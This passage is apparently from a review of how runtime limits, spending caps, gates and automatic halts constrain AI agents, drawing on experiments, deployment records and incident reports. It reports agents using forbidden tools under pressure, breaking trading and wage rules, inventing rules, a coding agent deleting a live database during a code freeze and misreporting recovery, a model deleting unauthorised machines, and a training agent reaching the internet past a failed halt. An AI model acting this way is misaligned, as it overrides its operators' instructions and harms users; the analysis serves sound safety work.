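The instruction worked at least as well as the limit for Gemini and Gemma but much worse for Llama. A fixed bet kept bankruptcy fairly low for all three models. The instruction also gave the models the right answer, which operators often won't know in advance. In the main experiment, stating the odds and the payout without giving the answer lowered bankruptcy by only 5 to 8 points among prompts of equal complexity.

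### Rule-breaking under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pressure makes agents use a forbidden tool. In each simulated task, an agent has a safe tool and a harmful one that would achieve the same result. The agent's instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error attributed to a technical fault elsewhere.

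The agent first gets up to 12 turns without pressure. It then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about, for example, deadlines, lost revenue or shrinking resources, with up to 12 more turns after each one. Across 12 models, agents used the harmful tool in an average of 18.6% of tasks before any pressure and 46.9% by the end. OpenAI's o3 went from 2.2% to 10.5%, GPT-4o from 4.7% to 46.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 37.1% to 79.0%. When asked directly, the models said in more than 99% of cases that the harmful tool was not allowed.

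These figures probably overstate the effect of pressure. An agent that resisted to the end had up to 156 turns to break the rule, compared with 12 in the baseline, and the safe tool failed throughout. With GPT-4o, more than 90% of violations came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests the messages mattered. But a neutral reminder that the task was unfinished might have had some of the same effect.

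*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) used a better control. Eight models each managed a simulated portfolio for 30 periods, with a limit on how much they could put into a risky asset. In one version the target return rose every ten periods, and in the other it stayed at its initial level. No model broke the limit while the target stayed the same. Once the target exceeded what a permitted trade could achieve, the average violation rate rose from 0% to 87.5%.

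In a similar test, agents set wages. In the last ten periods, the cost target of 2,200 yuan per worker was below the legal minimum wage of 2,320, and five of the eight models paid less than the minimum. In both tests, agents broke the rule when they could not otherwise meet the target. Because the change was sudden, a tripwire designed to detect a gradual rise in violations would have fired too late.

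The position limit in these tests was only a written rule. The software recorded violations after the trade but did not block them, so a gate that checked each trade before execution could have prevented every oversized one. The target would still have been unachievable, though, and an agent under the same pressure might have looked for another rule to break.

The lack of enforcement seems to have mattered more than the pressure in *EAIR* (2026), a test of agents working together in a simulated company. Each agent could approve payments to customers of up to $20, under a shared cap of $40 a quarter. Total payments exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those, several payments within the agents' individual limits added up to more than the cap. This happened in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A gate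 with one shared running total would have kept payments within the cap in every run.

According to *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), purchasing agents under pressure to complete tasks openly justified breaking the rules. A reviewer who reads their explanations might therefore catch some violations, but only after the fact.

### Does a runtime limit create the same pressure?

Unlike an ordinary runtime limit, the pressure in *PropensityBench* comes through messages from increasingly senior people, who may threaten the agent with replacement. They may also tell the agent that it has less than an hour or only one tool call left, but the software enforces neither limit, so the agent can carry on and use the forbidden tool. A real action budget would end the run when it ran out. An agent also can't feel pressure from a cap it doesn't know about.

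The scenario in which the safe tool fails is more realistic, because an agent meets much the same situation when a supplier's portal breaks or a gate rejects the approved way of doing a task. If an operator blocks or loses the safe route but leaves a harmful one open, some agents will take it.

A budget that is too small can also create pressure. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes resource scarcity as when following the rules takes more time or money than the agent has left, so it must either fail at the task or skip a safety check. This is plausible, and human traders also sometimes rush when they expect a market halt. But neither Sehwag and colleagues nor Ling and colleagues tightened an enforced budget and counted the violations. Their results show that agents break rules to reach goals, which is only indirect evidence that a tight runtime limit would make them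 do so.

### Agents that can see their remaining budget

Showing an agent its remaining budget can improve its accuracy. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-research agents up to 100 searches and 100 page views per question. After each tool result, a display showed how many of each the agent had used and how many remained. The display raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions.

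The display also reduced how much a tight ceiling lowered scores. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3% with a ceiling of ten for each tool and no display. Adding the display raised its score to 12.8%. This was about the same as the 12.6% it scored with a ceiling of 100 and no display, and it cost 31% less.

However, the display came with advice on how to use the tools at different budget levels, and the experiment didn't compare it with neutral text. Nabi and colleagues made that comparison in tests of program repair. Agents with a countdown of remaining tokens succeeded in 58.0% of runs, compared with 58.7% for agents that received an unrelated message each turn. Under a cap of about one attempt, announcing the budget lowered success by 4.2 percentage points compared with an unrelated sentence, although the true difference could be close to zero.

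The two tasks may explain the different results. An agent can count its remaining searches, but it can't easily predict how many tokens its next attempt will use. The search agents also had many more steps to plan than the repair agents. An operator should therefore try a budget display on long tasks where the budget is a number of actions, and compare it with a neutral message.

These experiments show little sign that seeing a budget makes agents rush. Stopping too early was a clearer problem. Without the budget display, Gemini averaged only about 14 searches per question under the ceiling of 100, because it concluded that it had found the answer or was stuck. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents could check their remaining tokens, computing power and time at any time. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, and one declared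 its project complete seven hours before the deadline. Two runs are too few to give a rate, but they show that agents with access to budget information don't always use it well.

A larger budget also helps only if the agent knows enough to use it. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied both budget and information on a task of estimating redshift, an astronomical measurement. A perfect score was 1, and a score below 0 was worse than always guessing the average. Agents with no extra information scored −0.43 with a short budget and −0.71 with a long one, probably because they pursued a wrong approach for longer. Agents given a description of the interface improved with the longer budget, from −0.61 to −0.38. Those given the full protocol scored 0.753 with either budget. Better information helped far more than any change to the budget, and a tight limit mainly reduced the harm done when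 agents lacked that information.

### Leaving the agent a safe way to stop

Operators can reduce pressure by treating an honest failure as an acceptable result. In *PropensityBench*, an agent could say it was giving up, but the software then sent it a stronger message. GPT-4o gave up at 52% of the pressure levels it reached. Ending the run the first time an agent gave up would have prevented any later use of the harmful tool.

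The budget should also leave room for required checks. If the invoice agent has to confirm that goods arrived, that call could have its own small allowance, so that a long search for a purchase order can't use it up. The allowance still needs a limit, because the portal may be broken. When the allowance runs out, the software should mark the invoice as unchecked and prevent the agent from recording it as reconciled.

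An agent's own forecasts can help it stop before it runs out of budget. *BAGEN* (2026) asked agents to estimate how much more of their budget a task would need, or to say that they couldn't finish within it. Stopping when an agent predicted failure could save a substantial part of the budget on runs that later failed, and for most combinations of model and task it would rarely have stopped a run that went on to succeed. But the agents underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. An operator could stop a run early when the agent predicts failure, but would still need a fixed cap for runs in which the agent underestimates what it needs.

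## Records of deployed agents

In 2026 several companies published records of how their AI agents behaved in use. These records cover far more activity than the experiments, so they can include rare losses as often as they actually occur. They also document limits that failed because of ordinary software problems or that users switched off. Their main weakness is that nobody assigned the limits at random. Users choose their own settings and tasks, so agents with a limit may differ from agents without one in many other ways.

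### Two fleets of trading agents

DX Research Group, a company that builds and runs trading agents, published the largest of these trading records. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's first fleet, which traded for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users deposited real money, in the cryptocurrency ether, into 3,505 software-controlled accounts called vaults. Each vault had its own agent, which traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that people buy mostly to speculate. About every five minutes, the agent decided whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Users could describe a strategy, adjust settings or pause the agent, but they couldn't choose its trades.

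Software outside the model enforced a maximum trade size, a list of permitted tokens and a limit on how far the price could slip before a trade went through. Of the trades that passed these checks and went to the blockchain, 99.9% settled. That figure leaves out malformed and rejected trades, so it doesn't measure how well the checks caught bad ones.

Most users still lost a lot of money. The median vault ended with 49% of its starting value, and only 16.2% of vaults made a profit. None of the limits that Barton and colleagues name capped a vault's total loss, so an agent could lose most of a vault's money without breaking a rule. Limits on single vaults also could not prevent many agents from crowding into the same trade. On one day, 1,544 agents bought the same token within an hour.

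*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) extends the record to about six months with a second fleet, which began trading in June. The fleet had 500 to 599 agents in total, with 91 to 117 active at a time. Most had paper accounts, which start with $10,000 of pretend money and trade at live prices, but a few users traded real money.

These agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of an asset and never expire. The contracts allow leverage, which means holding a position larger than the stake. At 5× leverage, the median in this fleet, an agent with a $1,000 stake holds a $5,000 position. A 2% price move against the agent costs it $100, or 10% of the stake.

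If losses use up nearly the whole stake, the exchange liquidates (closes) the position. At 5× leverage, that takes a price move of almost 20%. Liquidation is an automatic halt, but it exists to protect the exchange and its other customers, and by then the agent's owner has lost almost all of the stake.

A stop/target bracket closes a position much earlier. It is a pair of standing orders that the software places when the agent opens the position. With a 2%/4% bracket, the position closes if the price moves 2% against the agent or 4% in its favour. The stop caps the loss on that position, while the target only takes profits.

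### What a bracket would have added

Barton and colleagues recalculated the results of 6,400 closed positions as if each had carried a 2%/4% bracket from the start. The average result improved by 0.390 percentage points per position (95% interval 0.213 to 0.565), or about $20 on a $5,000 position.

Of the total improvement, 59% came from 205 positions that had ended in liquidation. The bracket improved these by an average of 717 basis points, which is about 23 basis points when spread over all 6,400 positions (205 × 717 / 6,400).

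| Positions | Number | Average gain from the bracket (basis points) | Contribution to the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended in liquidation | 205 | 717 | 23.0 |
| All others | 6,195 | 16.6 | 16.1 |
| Total | 6,400 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

The liquidated positions made up 3.2% of the total but accounted for 74% of gross losses. This is the pattern the persistent-fault model predicts.

The other 16 basis points are weaker evidence for loss limits, because the profit target may have produced much of that gain. According to Barton and colleagues, 43.2% of positions were up at least 3% at some point in their first 24 hours, yet almost half of those closed at a loss. A profit target would have helped these positions even without a loss limit.

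The bracket did not make the fleet profitable. Barton and colleagues tested 16 exit rules, and 11 clearly improved on the agents' own exits. But even the best left an average loss of 9.5 basis points per position, with an interval from a loss of 25.1 to a gain of 8.2. Not trading would probably have done slightly better. The agents' bets were bad on average, as in the slot-machine games, so almost any limit was likely to help. The same bracket could cost money if the agents' trades were good.

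The 39.0 figure is also calculated from recorded prices, so no agent had to react to being stopped. An agent whose position closed early might have opened another bad one straight away, which would have reduced the gain. As Ray showed for gates, only runs with the bracket in place could settle this.

Another problem is that the paper accounts had no slippage, the difference between the price a trader expects and the price the trader gets. In a fast fall, a real 2% stop might sell at a loss of 3% or more. The simulated exchange also liquidated positions about twice as late as the real one would. The real exchange's rules would probably cause more liquidations for the bracket to prevent, but each would be smaller, so the net effect is unclear.

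DX Research Group built the fleet and chose the exit rules to test, so it has an interest in showing that engineering around the model matters. But it also reports, against its commercial interest, that the fleet had lost $217,000 by late July and won a smaller share of its trades than ordinary traders on the same exchange did.

### Which positions ended in liquidation

A narrower rule might have prevented most of the liquidations. Of the 205, 128 came from agents that followed recent price trends and were set to the maximum trading frequency. These agents held about 11% of positions, which implies that roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with about 1.4% for the other agents. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions.

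An operator could forbid that combination of settings with one line of code. But users chose their own settings, and those who picked the maximum frequency may also have wanted more risk. If forced to a lower frequency, some might have raised their leverage instead. The comparison justifies testing the rule on randomly chosen accounts, but it is not a reliable way to estimate how many liquidations the rule would prevent.

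### Records in which stops were already in place

*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, the trading company Hygentra's record of four agents, helps explain why a stop can add a lot in one fleet and almost nothing in another. The agents closed 2,627 positions between February and August 2026, mostly in simulation, and already had stops. About 97.5% of their gross losses fell within those stops, so perfectly capping the losses beyond them barely changed expected profit. The one agent that lost money won too few trades, which a tighter loss limit wouldn't fix.

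*Optimal Stop-Loss and Take-Profit Parameterization for Autonomous Trading Agent Swarm* (Li, Laryea and Ihlamur, 2026) examines whether an existing stop-loss was too loose. It replays more than 900 trades from a working group of agents under 8,960 combinations of exit rules. The best combination used a 10% stop instead of the system's existing 25%, and raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.419 to 0.525.

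This is weak support for tighter stops, because the best of nearly 9,000 combinations will look good partly by luck, and this one also changed several other exit rules. When Li and colleagues first held back the most recent trades as a test, the results were terrible, with Sharpe ratios as low as −5, because those trades fell in the opening phase of a war. They then shuffled the trades before splitting them, which put trades from the crisis in both halves. A live fleet has to trade in future conditions that weren't available when its rules were chosen, so the first test is probably closer to what it would face.

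### Different models in the same fleet

Barton and colleagues also tested whether another model would have made better decisions than the fleet's own. They captured 416 situations that agents had faced over seven days and gave each one to three frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen 3.7 models. They scored every decision by its regret, the gap between its result and the best result available in hindsight. Average regret ranged from 263.27 to 264.37 basis points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

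The best and worst models were therefore 1.1 basis points apart, while the bracket was worth 39.0. For this fleet, adding a bracket looks like a much better investment than changing models, especially as Claude Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheapest of the three. The two figures measure different things, though, because the replay scored single decisions in frozen situations, whereas the bracket affected whole positions from opening to close. A model that was better at cutting losses over several hours might show no advantage in the replay. The replay also can't establish what any of the models would earn in live trading.

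A more basic limitation is that the replay didn't include a better trader. When the researchers forced the models to pick a trade, their picks ranked about as well as random ones. Switching among these three models therefore wouldn't give an operator better judgement, and the replay couldn't measure how valuable better judgement would be. In the Beer Game, a stronger model saved more than a spending cap did, but good ordering is a skill that a model can learn, while short-term price movements are far harder to predict.

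Post-training might do more than switching models. DX Research Group trained a model on 41,203 of the fleet's own turns, and its score on an internal decision test, where lower is better, improved from 119 to 96. Barton and colleagues give no trading results for this model, so nobody can yet compare it with the bracket.

Live results alone would be a poor way to rank models, because a company that ran each model once could easily mistake luck for a better agent. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested six models on replays of three periods of US stock prices. None of the 91 runs showed significant skill at picking stocks. Returns from two runs of the same model differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points, while the best and worst models in the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart.

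A fixed setting sometimes does about as well as a model's judgement. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that advised a portfolio on how much cash to hold. In a replay of 119 trading dates, its advice led to a 5% reserve almost every day, and a fixed 5% reserve gave a similar return without the model. The results were too uncertain to rank the two. Fixed rules are not necessarily cautious, though. The actual paper-trading account ran on them throughout and returned 34.5%, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, but its largest fall from a peak was 26.8%, compared with the fund's 6.3%.

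### What instructions changed

Barton and colleagues tried to make agents more careful by requiring them, before opening a position, to calculate and state their liquidation distance, which is how far the price would have to move to trigger liquidation. Agents stated it in 45.0% of the turns in which they opened a position. They chose the same position sizes whether or not they had stated it. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation more often than those without (5.8% compared with 1.2%).

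Barton and colleagues suggest that agents stated the distance mainly when they were already planning an aggressive trade, so the higher rate probably doesn't mean that stating it was harmful. The same selection makes it hard to rule out a small benefit without comparing similar trades with and without the requirement. The record does show that the calculation didn't lead to visibly smaller positions.

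The researchers conclude more broadly that changing the order software works better than instructing the agent. That seems right for this fleet's liquidations, but their own data include a clear exception. When users named a leverage in their written strategy, the agents' actual leverage followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Those instructions specified a number, whereas the liquidation instruction asked for some arithmetic and did not change the decision.

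Other records suggest that specific instructions can change ordinary behaviour. Wang added a prompt rule that called for 30% cash in uncertain markets. In all six paired runs, the agent held less in stocks, by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and its largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. Before the vault fleet launched, Barton and colleagues removed rule-like wording from the prompt and told agents not to invent rules. In tests, the share of sell decisions that cited an invented rule fell from 57% to 3%.

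The improvement was less complete in live trading. Fabricated claims appeared in 13.3% of trades early in the vault fleet's run and still appeared in 6.1% three weeks later, although these figures may cover more kinds of fabrication than the test did.

### Limits that were not in force

A bracket works only if its orders reach the exchange. In one 48-hour period, agents in the second DX fleet opened 35 positions, but 24 of them had no protective trigger because the software had hit a quota on triggers and did not retry after the error. If triggers had kept failing at that rate, regardless of how risky the positions were, the bracket's average gain would have fallen from 39.0 basis points to about 12. Two days are too few to establish a normal failure rate, but they show that a limit can be worth much less in use than in a calculation.

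Barton and colleagues propose opening the position and placing its trigger as a single operation, so that if one fails, neither goes ahead. Some failures would then prevent trades that might have made money, but that would be well worth accepting in a fleet whose average trade lost money.

Hygentra's record contains two similar lapses. One agent had a limit of five open positions but held more than five for 28 days, reaching seven at one point. It was the most profitable of the four agents, so anyone checking only returns would have had no reason to investigate it. Then, from 13 to 25 August, a configuration change switched off every agent's stops and targets while engineers moved the system to new infrastructure.

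The second lapse is much better evidence that stops can fail unnoticed than that agents are better off without them. During the outage, processes other than the stops closed 30 positions. Removing these trades lowers one agent's summed returns from +9.9 to −4.7 percentage points and another's from +37.0 to +29.6, so those agents did well without their stops. But cryptocurrency prices rose sharply during the outage, and positions left open in a sharp fall could have produced the opposite result.

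Controlled experiments would rarely reveal such failures, because researchers usually make sure that a limit works before they measure its effect. An operator should check the live system for open positions that are missing their stops, and count them.

### How often people and agents stop the work

Records of coding agents measure when the agents stop instead of their profits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and stopping, and can include many passes through the loop. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes.

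Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Automatic approval of every action also became more common with experience, rising from about 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic infers that people stop checking each action and start watching for trouble. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

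Anthropic grouped 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, users were supplying missing technical information or correcting the agent. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An action budget or a time limit could replace the user's interruption only in that 17%, which amounts to about 1.5% of turns even at the higher interruption rate of 9%.

The agent also stops itself. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude paused to ask a question more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Only 11% of stops were requests for approval before taking an action, so most pauses were about getting the task right and few were about preventing harm.

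These are rates of stopping and don't include error rates. Anthropic notes that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Anthropic also used Claude to classify the reasons, which could have introduced mistakes.

Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. This fits the idea that better agents need less outside intervention. But the model, the software around it and the users' skill could all have changed in that time, so these figures can't show how much each contributed.

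Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible, so stopping the agent afterwards could not undo them.

### Permission prompts and automatic approval

Claude Code originally had a pre-execution gate that asked the user to approve each command that could change something. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. That could simply mean most commands were safe, so Anthropic also tested people on commands known to be dangerous.

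A research firm hired 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Adding more requests can therefore make each one less effective.

Auto mode replaces the user with a second AI model, which reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers were not risking their own projects, so developers may be more careful in their real work, but the gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it. Software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but points out that 11% of the commands still got through.

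Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates from three other tests of an earlier version.

| What the check got wrong | Sample | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action by Anthropic staff's agents | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Missed a real action that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% |
| Missed an artificial attempt to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday mistakes, but it represents only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

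Auto mode relies on judgement, like the model-based checks in *GuardianAgentBench*, but it also includes one crude limit. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and prompts the user to take over. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the run.

This automatic halt guards against an agent that keeps looking for a way around a block. It should rarely fire by mistake in short sessions. If 0.4% of harmless actions are falsely blocked, an agent would take an average of about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 false blocks. An agent on a very long unattended run could reach that total without doing anything wrong, and would then lose its unfinished work. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely unlikely if errors were independent, but an agent that retries a similar action may be wrongly blocked each time. Neither post reports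 how often the halt fires or how often it is justified, so operators who rely on long runs should measure this themselves.

A single false block usually does little harm, because the run continues. If a false block ended the run, a 0.4% error rate would stop about 55% of runs with 200 harmless actions, well above the 4% limit on lost sound runs in the earlier worked example.

The company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful, but the figure could include many useful blocks or very few. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session that sent 26 harmless actions to the check would have about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

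Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is encouraging, but the rates depend on how often the systems flag each kind of session. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 12 of them harmful, and all 12 were flagged. If the systems flagged 190 manual sessions and 500 auto-mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode had prevented nothing. Users also chose their own mode, and the sample included only accounts that had agreed to share data. The test with paid testers is better evidence because auto mode and the testers judged the same commands.

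People who find a limit annoying often remove it. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks, and that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically. An experiment that compares a limit with no limit won't measure this if participants can't switch the limit off. A slightly looser check that people keep on may prevent more harm than a stricter one they disable.

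Auto mode reduces that temptation by asking less often. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Some companies have added fixed rules for actions they don't want a model to judge. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete whole folders. An engineering manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people on his behalf.

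## Incident reports: limits that were missing, failed to fire or did harm

Incident reports describe single failures, sometimes minute by minute, so a reader can work out how much harm a given limit would have prevented in each case. But they don't show what the same limit would do on days without an incident.

### An accounting agent with no ceiling

Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells an incident from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, Mandiant. A financial-services company assigned an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record, and each attempt triggered more paid calls. In under an hour, the agent made over 15,000 calls, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted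 live business transactions.

This is a persistent fault, and it cost as much as the invented one in the earlier mathematical model. The calls averaged about $3.33 each and came at 250 a minute or faster. If they were evenly spaced and equally expensive, simple limits would have had roughly these effects:

| Limit | Time until the agent stops | Cost of calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | Just under an hour | $50,000 |
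| 5,000 calls | 20 minutes | $16,700 |
| 1,000 calls | 4 minutes | $3,300 |
| 200 calls | 48 seconds | $670 |
| $500, checked before each call | 36 seconds | $500 |
| Four failed attempts, at ten calls each | 10 seconds | $130 |

Even a very loose cap would have saved two-thirds of the money. An alert would have saved less. If one had gone out at $500 and someone had taken 15 minutes to respond, the bill would have reached about $13,000.

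Churchill recommends capping both the rate of calls and the total. A rate cap alone only slows the loss. At 60 calls a minute, the agent would still have spent $200 a minute, or $12,000 an hour, until somebody noticed.

The savings don't include the cost of false stops, because nobody has published how many calls the agent needed on a normal run. A cap of 200 calls would have saved about $49,300, enough to cover 493 false stops at the earlier model's figure of $100 each. If the agent ran every night and a fault like this happened once in ten years, the cap could have caused a false stop on about one night in seven and still broken even.

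A more sensible agent would also have prevented nearly all of the loss by giving up on the record after a few failures and reporting it. That doesn't take much intelligence, and the company could have trained or instructed the agent to do it. The cap's advantage is that nobody would have had to anticipate null values. Churchill argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have revealed the problem, because no attacker was involved. That is true of tests that only simulate attackers, but a tester who fed the agent a few damaged records might well have found it.

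A cap on calls would have done less to prevent the disrupted transactions. The agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, so one of its first 200 calls could have damaged them. Churchill suggests letting such an agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check would apply. This would have protected the databases even if the loop had run for the full hour.

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes an engineer, Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, who warns of the same pattern in agents that repair computer systems. The harm there would be an outage rather than a bill. A spending cap would not stop it, but a limit on the number of repairs might.

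### Caps that worked from late figures

A spending cap can fail when spending figures arrive late. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's cloud service logs a call to a model within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later. A halt based on billing data would have saved the accounting company nothing. Counting logged calls, with a five-minute delay, would have stopped the agent after another 1,250 calls, or about $4,200.

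Spending is usually a better trigger than the number of calls, but if the operator can see calls within minutes and spending only the next day, counting calls is much safer. It is better still to keep the count in the software that makes the calls, where there is no delay.

A practitioner quoted by InfoQ makes a similar point about a $14,000 bill run up with a stolen access key. AWS evaluates its automatic budget actions only when it refreshes its spending figures, so the thief could have spent the whole amount before the block took effect.

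Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports a worse result. Jesse Davies, an AI consultant, had left an access key in a published project, and an attacker used it to send more than 60,000 requests overnight. Davies had a budget of about $7 and the account had a spending cap of $1,400, but the bill came to about $18,400, about 13 times the cap. The delay in Google's enforced caps may explain some of the overspending.

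No agent made a mistake in this case, so a better agent policy could not have helped. A working cap would have limited the loss whether the requests came from a thief or a faulty agent, an advantage that comparisons between limits and better agents tend to leave out.

### Deletions that take one command

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent repeatedly to change nothing. It ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

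A limit on the number of actions would not have helped, because the deletion took one command, as in the earlier model of one irreversible action. A spending cap would not have helped either, because the command cost almost nothing to run.

A limit on permissions would have prevented the incident. An agent that has a password only for a test copy of the database can run any command without affecting the live records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development and production databases automatically. With this separation, someone has to approve each change before it reaches the live system, but for most businesses this is a minor inconvenience.

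Better judgement would also have prevented the deletion. The agent did not follow a clear instruction, an ordinary failure of policy that newer models should commit less often, though how much less often is uncertain. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 describes a similar error in a simulation of the company's internal use. A user authorised the deletion of virtual machines (computers that exist only as software) 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working files by force. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

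A pre-execution gate could have caught this by comparing the name of each machine to be deleted with the list {1, 2, 3} and rejecting any deletion not on it. This check doesn't require knowing what is on the machines, but someone has to turn the user's request into a list. If a confused agent writes the list, it can include the wrong machines, and the gate will allow their deletion.

A gate can also fail because it checks the wrong detail of an action. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, describes a test in which Mandiant's staff tricked a company's internal AI assistant into copying confidential code to a GitHub account that the testers controlled. The company's controls allowed it because GitHub was on a list of approved sites. The list worked as designed, but it should have listed approved accounts instead of sites.

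Lemkin got his data back, so the most valuable safeguard in his case may have been the ability to undo the deletion. If a system keeps deleted data for a few days and the agent can't permanently erase it, the data can be recovered during that time even if the agent judges badly and no gate blocks the deletion.

Deletion seems to be a common kind of harm. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection of incidents from the data-security company Cyera, includes 137 that involved real-world damage. Its text counts 65 cases of deletion and 19 of financial harm, while its chart shows 69 and 10. On either count, about half of the cases were deletions, and at most 14% were runaway bills and trading losses, which loss caps address most directly. The true proportions may be quite different, because a deleted database is probably more likely to be reported than a wasted $300. Still, an operator who sets only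 a spending cap has probably not addressed the larger problem of deletion.

### An automatic halt that did not fire

On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the times from OpenAI's incident report. An alert went out about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

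So the monitoring worked but the halt failed. Stan's account doesn't explain why, or why people then took so long. The staff may have spent the time deciding what to do, or they may have decided quickly and had trouble carrying it out, and each problem would need a different remedy.

OpenAI has since described faster stops. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI listed this system among its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on those safeguards, adds that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI also halts a process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls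 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

The table applies these rules to the September timings.

| How the run ends | Minutes from first query to stop |
|---|---|
| By hand, as it happened | about 162 |
| Automatically, 30 minutes after an unresolved alert | about 42 |
| Staff order a halt as soon as they acknowledge the alert | about 16 |
| Automatically, on the alert | about 13 |

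Most of the saving comes from removing the wait between the alert and the order to stop. Cutting the last step from a few minutes to 35 seconds saves much less. The first 12 minutes remain in every row because a halt can't start until something detects the problem.

An untested halt is less useful than its design suggests. Suppose that the automatic halt stops a run in 13 minutes nine times in ten, and that when it fails, staff take 162 minutes, as they did in September. The average time to a stop is then 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 162, or about 28 minutes. If the 30-minute rule always catches the failures, the average falls to about 16 minutes. A slow but reliable backup is therefore worth adding to a fast halt that sometimes fails, as long as the same bug can't disable both. An operator can also test the halt by occasionally triggering a false alert and checking whether the run stops. California's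 governor ordered something similar two days before the incident, when he told state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

An agent with better judgement would have kept to its assigned environment and sent no queries, so the halt would have been unnecessary. But this agent was still in training, which was meant to change its policy, so nobody could yet rely on that policy. This is close to the strongest case for an outside stop. OpenAI wrote that it would not resume training that model, and it paused training and testing of its most capable models.

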